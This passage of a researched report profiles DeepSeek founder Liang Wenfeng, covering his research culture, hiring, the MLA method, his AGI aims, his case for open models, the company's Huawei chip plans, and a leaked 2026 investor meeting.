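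That may change with V5, DeepSeek's next-generation model. In November, Chinese media cited industry sources who said DeepSeek planned to train it on Huawei hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Levi Li (2026) named the chip and the year in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. Patel, who once estimated that DeepSeek had a large hidden stock of Nvidia chips, now thinks that it "cannot buy the compute it needs". In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

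Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend chips, far fewer than DeepSeek would need to match the largest American models. Liang told investors in May that training a model of that size would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford it even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from its first funding round. His ratio of four Ascends to one GB300 is reasonable for inference, but by Cunningham's ratio for training, DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends.

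## The 31 January 2025 profile: Liang's research culture, hiring and aims

Olcott published a profile of Liang a week after she and Wu described his chips. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, ran it in Spanish. MoneyWeek's *Deepseek's Liang Wenfeng* quotes a phrase from the English version, which calls Liang "the mysterious man" behind a panic in Silicon Valley. He had gone home with security guards to Mililing, a farming village in Guangdong province, for the Lunar New Year. Neither he nor DeepSeek answered the FT's request for comment.

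Villagers told Olcott that Liang's parents and grandfather were teachers. One of Liang's teachers remembered him as a well-mannered boy who was good at mathematics and liked comics. He left school in 2002, took two degrees at Zhejiang University and wrote a thesis on motion-detection algorithms. After graduating in 2010, he used algorithms to trade shares, at first on his own account.

In the first Waves interview, Yu (2023) described more setbacks during those years. Liang rented a cheap place in Chengdu, tried to apply AI in several fields and failed repeatedly before he turned to finance. A friend building flying machines in Shenzhen had asked him to join, and that friend's company became the drone maker DJI.

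Olcott's best evidence about Liang's working habits came from two fund managers. One, a rival who had known him for years, called him a true engineer who writes code every day while his competitors manage people and funds. The other said that Liang can talk at length about a subject that interests him but often goes quiet without warning because he is thinking. DeepSeek's researchers and others in the industry had similarly told Waves in 2024 that he read papers, wrote code and joined group discussions like everyone else, and seemed more like a geek than a boss. The description of Liang as a researcher is the best-supported part of the profile because it comes from people both inside and outside the company.

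The profile has much less on how DeepSeek works. Olcott quoted villagers, a teacher, fund managers and another trader, who hoped Liang's success would make Beijing kinder to quant funds. None of them worked at DeepSeek. Olcott and Wu's article adds that staff pay is competitive. The passages others have quoted from McMorrow's article add nothing about staff. Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's hiring and management comes from Liang himself, in the two Waves interviews.

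### Hiring for ability over experience

Liang told Yu in 2023 that High-Flyer filled its core technical jobs mainly with new graduates and people a year or two out of university. He said an experienced person will tell you at once how to do something, while an inexperienced one has to keep trying and may find a solution that suits the present problem better. He didn't rule out experienced people, but he cared more about ability.

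Liang's example was the fund's sales staff. One of his two best salespeople had exported German machinery and the other had written software for a securities firm. The sales team achieved nothing in its first year. High-Flyer could wait because it set no sales quotas, and Liang said the fund later sold mainly to clients directly, without sharing its fees with middlemen. He chose a case that had worked, but it also shows that his approach needs an employer who can afford a bad first year.

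Liang described DeepSeek in similar terms in July 2024, in the second Waves interview, published in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had said that DeepSeek must have hired a group of unfathomable geniuses. Liang replied that they were mostly new graduates of top universities, fourth- or fifth-year doctoral students, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. He accepted that the world's 50 best AI researchers might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself.

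This is Liang's own description of his staff. The New York Times reported that people with a love of literature had also joined the engineering teams to help refine the models, in a story that The Star reprinted as *Who is the founder of the AI startup DeepSeek?* (2025). The high pay that Olcott and Wu reported suggests that Liang was not hiring young people to save money.

### Few managers, and an idea that worked

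Liang said in 2023 that innovation needs as little management as possible. High-Flyer had no written company culture, because he thought rules got in the way. It also had no key performance indicators (KPIs), the numerical targets many companies use to judge staff. He relied on hiring people who shared the firm's values and on leaders setting an example.

By 2024 Liang was describing DeepSeek as entirely "bottom-up". People found their own roles, and anyone with an idea could recruit interested colleagues and use the training cluster without asking permission. Staff told Yu that some meeting rooms had doors on both sides so that people could wander into a discussion. But Liang also said that when an idea showed promise, the company assigned people and chips to it from the top, a qualification that retellings often omit.

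His main example was multi-head latent attention, or MLA, a method that DeepSeek introduced in V2. A language model uses the earlier text to generate each new token, so the chip stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. MLA compresses those numbers, and Yu reported that it needs only 5% to 13% of the memory of the usual method. The chip can then serve more users at once, which lowers the cost of each answer.

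Liang said the idea for MLA came from a young researcher who had studied how attention methods were developing and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Yu had already heard that the method began with one researcher's personal interest, but the details of its origin come from Liang. DeepSeek published the method and built V2 on it. An AI researcher told Waves that other companies would have rejected such an idea at the outset for lack of confidence. But MLA also depended on the company's resources, not only on its researchers' freedom.

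### AGI before revenue

Olcott gave AGI as Liang's declared goal, and a fund manager in her article joked, perhaps only half joking, that it would let Liang remove the human factor entirely. Liang had given Yu a more considered reason in 2023. He suspected that human thought is essentially a process of language, so human-like AI might emerge from language models. He called this a hypothesis and said testing it excited him. In 2024 he thought AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would come within his lifetime.

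DeepSeek's conduct at the time fitted the claim that research came before revenue. Yu wrote in 2024 that of China's seven leading model start-ups, only DeepSeek had no consumer application and had not fully worked out how to make money. But this was not entirely Liang's choice. He said in 2023 that DeepSeek was talking to possible funders, but that venture capitalists were hesitant because they wanted quick products and a way to sell their stakes. So his decision to take outside money in 2026 was less of a reversal than it looked.

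His remarks about prices are harder to take at face value. V2 cost users about 1 yuan per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and large Chinese companies soon cut their own prices. Liang said that he had not meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek charged only slightly more than its costs. In February 2025, however, the company published an analysis of what R1 could earn through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model for a fee. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* gives the figures as $562,027 a day and a profit margin of 545%, which implies running costs of about $87,000 a day. R1 is a different model from V2, and the calculation leaves out research costs, but DeepSeek could clearly charge low prices without settling for small profits.

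### Open models and original work

Liang's reasons for openness changed between the interviews. In 2023 he wanted small developers to have cheap access to large models, so that a few companies did not monopolise the technology. A year later he argued that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. Publishing also gave researchers the satisfaction of seeing others use their work.

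Liang promised in 2024 that DeepSeek would not become a closed company, and its releases support that promise. According to ChinaTalk, every model since R1 has come out under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it commercially. DeepSeek gives up income that a closed laboratory might collect, because companies that run the models on their own machines pay it no fee. Liang's claim that openness cost DeepSeek nothing is therefore overstated.

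His third aim was for China to contribute original research. Liang thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was originality versus imitation, rather than the year or two that people often cited. He also had a practical reason to want new designs. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed four times the computing power of the best foreign ones for the same result, twice as much because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently.

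MLA is the best evidence that DeepSeek acted on this aim. Foreign specialists praised the V2 paper, but Liang said V2 would have been quite ordinary among American innovations and that people were surprised because a Chinese company had made it. He was optimistic about China's prospects partly because parents had changed their minds about studying since his childhood. In the 1990s, when there was easy money to be made in Guangdong, parents would visit his father, a primary school teacher, and say that studying was useless.

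No view of Liang's on AI safety or risk appears in either Waves interview, in Olcott's profile, or in what other outlets have quoted from the two earlier FT articles.

### Li Qiang, Xi Jinping and the national cause

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. Olcott reported that Liang was the only AI leader there, and that Li's government urged him and a small group of other entrepreneurs to make technological breakthroughs for the country. In February, Liang was among the technology executives invited to meet Xi Jinping, according to Time's profile *Liang Wenfeng*.

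These meetings show that Beijing valued DeepSeek, but not that Liang had sought its approval. He had been calling for original Chinese research since before the company was famous. By 2026 he seemed more comfortable with the national role. ChinaTalk noted that he spoke to investors of a "historic mission" when discussing China's dependence on foreign chips.

He also told them that DeepSeek had to support itself because the government would not give him a single cent. Strictly speaking, that soon became untrue, when a state fund supplied about 2% of the first funding round. ChinaTalk read the remark as a reassurance to investors that DeepSeek would manage its finances carefully.

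According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese chip industry. He said the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, the remark lends some support to American suspicions that DeepSeek obtained restricted hardware, but it doesn't reveal which chips or how many.

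### What Liang told his investors

The leaked transcript of the May 2026 meeting is the fullest record of Liang's views since the Waves interviews. It remains unconfirmed, and describing his researchers as happy and loyal would have helped Liang raise money.

Liang's approach to working life had changed little. Royle (2026), in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*, contrasted his remarks with "996", the Chinese practice of working 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Liang said DeepSeek still had no KPIs and that its staff rarely worked overtime, because people can't do research under constant pressure. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, adds that he tried to limit assigned work to half of each person's time and let them spend the rest as they liked.

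He also said that he made decisions by consensus and that DeepSeek's staff were very ordinary people. He had told Yu much the same about the V2 team. This is all the founder's account, and no employee's version of the hours or the free half of the week has appeared alongside it.

According to a translation in The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing the examples from which a model learns. DeepSeek could not afford to buy enough high-quality data. Few researchers would choose this work. It could fit within the assigned half of their time, but it is very different from the free exploration that produced MLA.

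Liang's route to AGI had changed more than his working methods. In 2024 he named three bets: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality, meaning models that handle images and sound as well as text. Two years later he considered multimodality useful in products but no longer part of the main research effort, according to remarks collected by the Chinese outlet Elsewhere. His priority was now continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its training. He hoped such a model could help build its successor, and he expected robots to come last. He admitted that nobody had yet found a method that worked.

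### Have the aims held?

There is a good case that they have. Feng (2026) found that Liang repeatedly returned to "restraint" in the meeting, by which he meant giving up some profit and some products to improve the chances of reaching AGI. He said that DeepSeek would release even its strongest model openly. In 2025 the company considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them, and it kept them only because users were loyal. Jiang also reported that Liang repeatedly stressed AGI to investors, and the terms of the funding round left them very little power to make him change course.

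The argument that DeepSeek is changing is based on what it has begun to do. Liang rejected a comparison with Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, because DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, had to make money. He expected several hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, and said the company could support itself by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped. According to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, DeepSeek was recruiting people for products based on agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, but was still moving more slowly than its rivals.

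Competition seems to be changing DeepSeek more than its investors are. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek didn't really care what ByteDance did, but The Information reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising money. Rivals were also trying to hire its staff. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described a ban on poaching employees as the firmest condition of the funding round. Liang told investors that he was certain to achieve AGI if he could keep his team stable, so he worried more about losing staff than customers.

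Liang has held to his aims more fully than he has kept his early independence. Outsiders can verify that DeepSeek still publishes its models and puts general research ahead of consumer products, but not whether its researchers really control half their time. That freedom would also be the hardest thing for a larger company with public shareholders to preserve. When Liang first faced outside scrutiny, he was reportedly furious about the leak, according to ChinaTalk.
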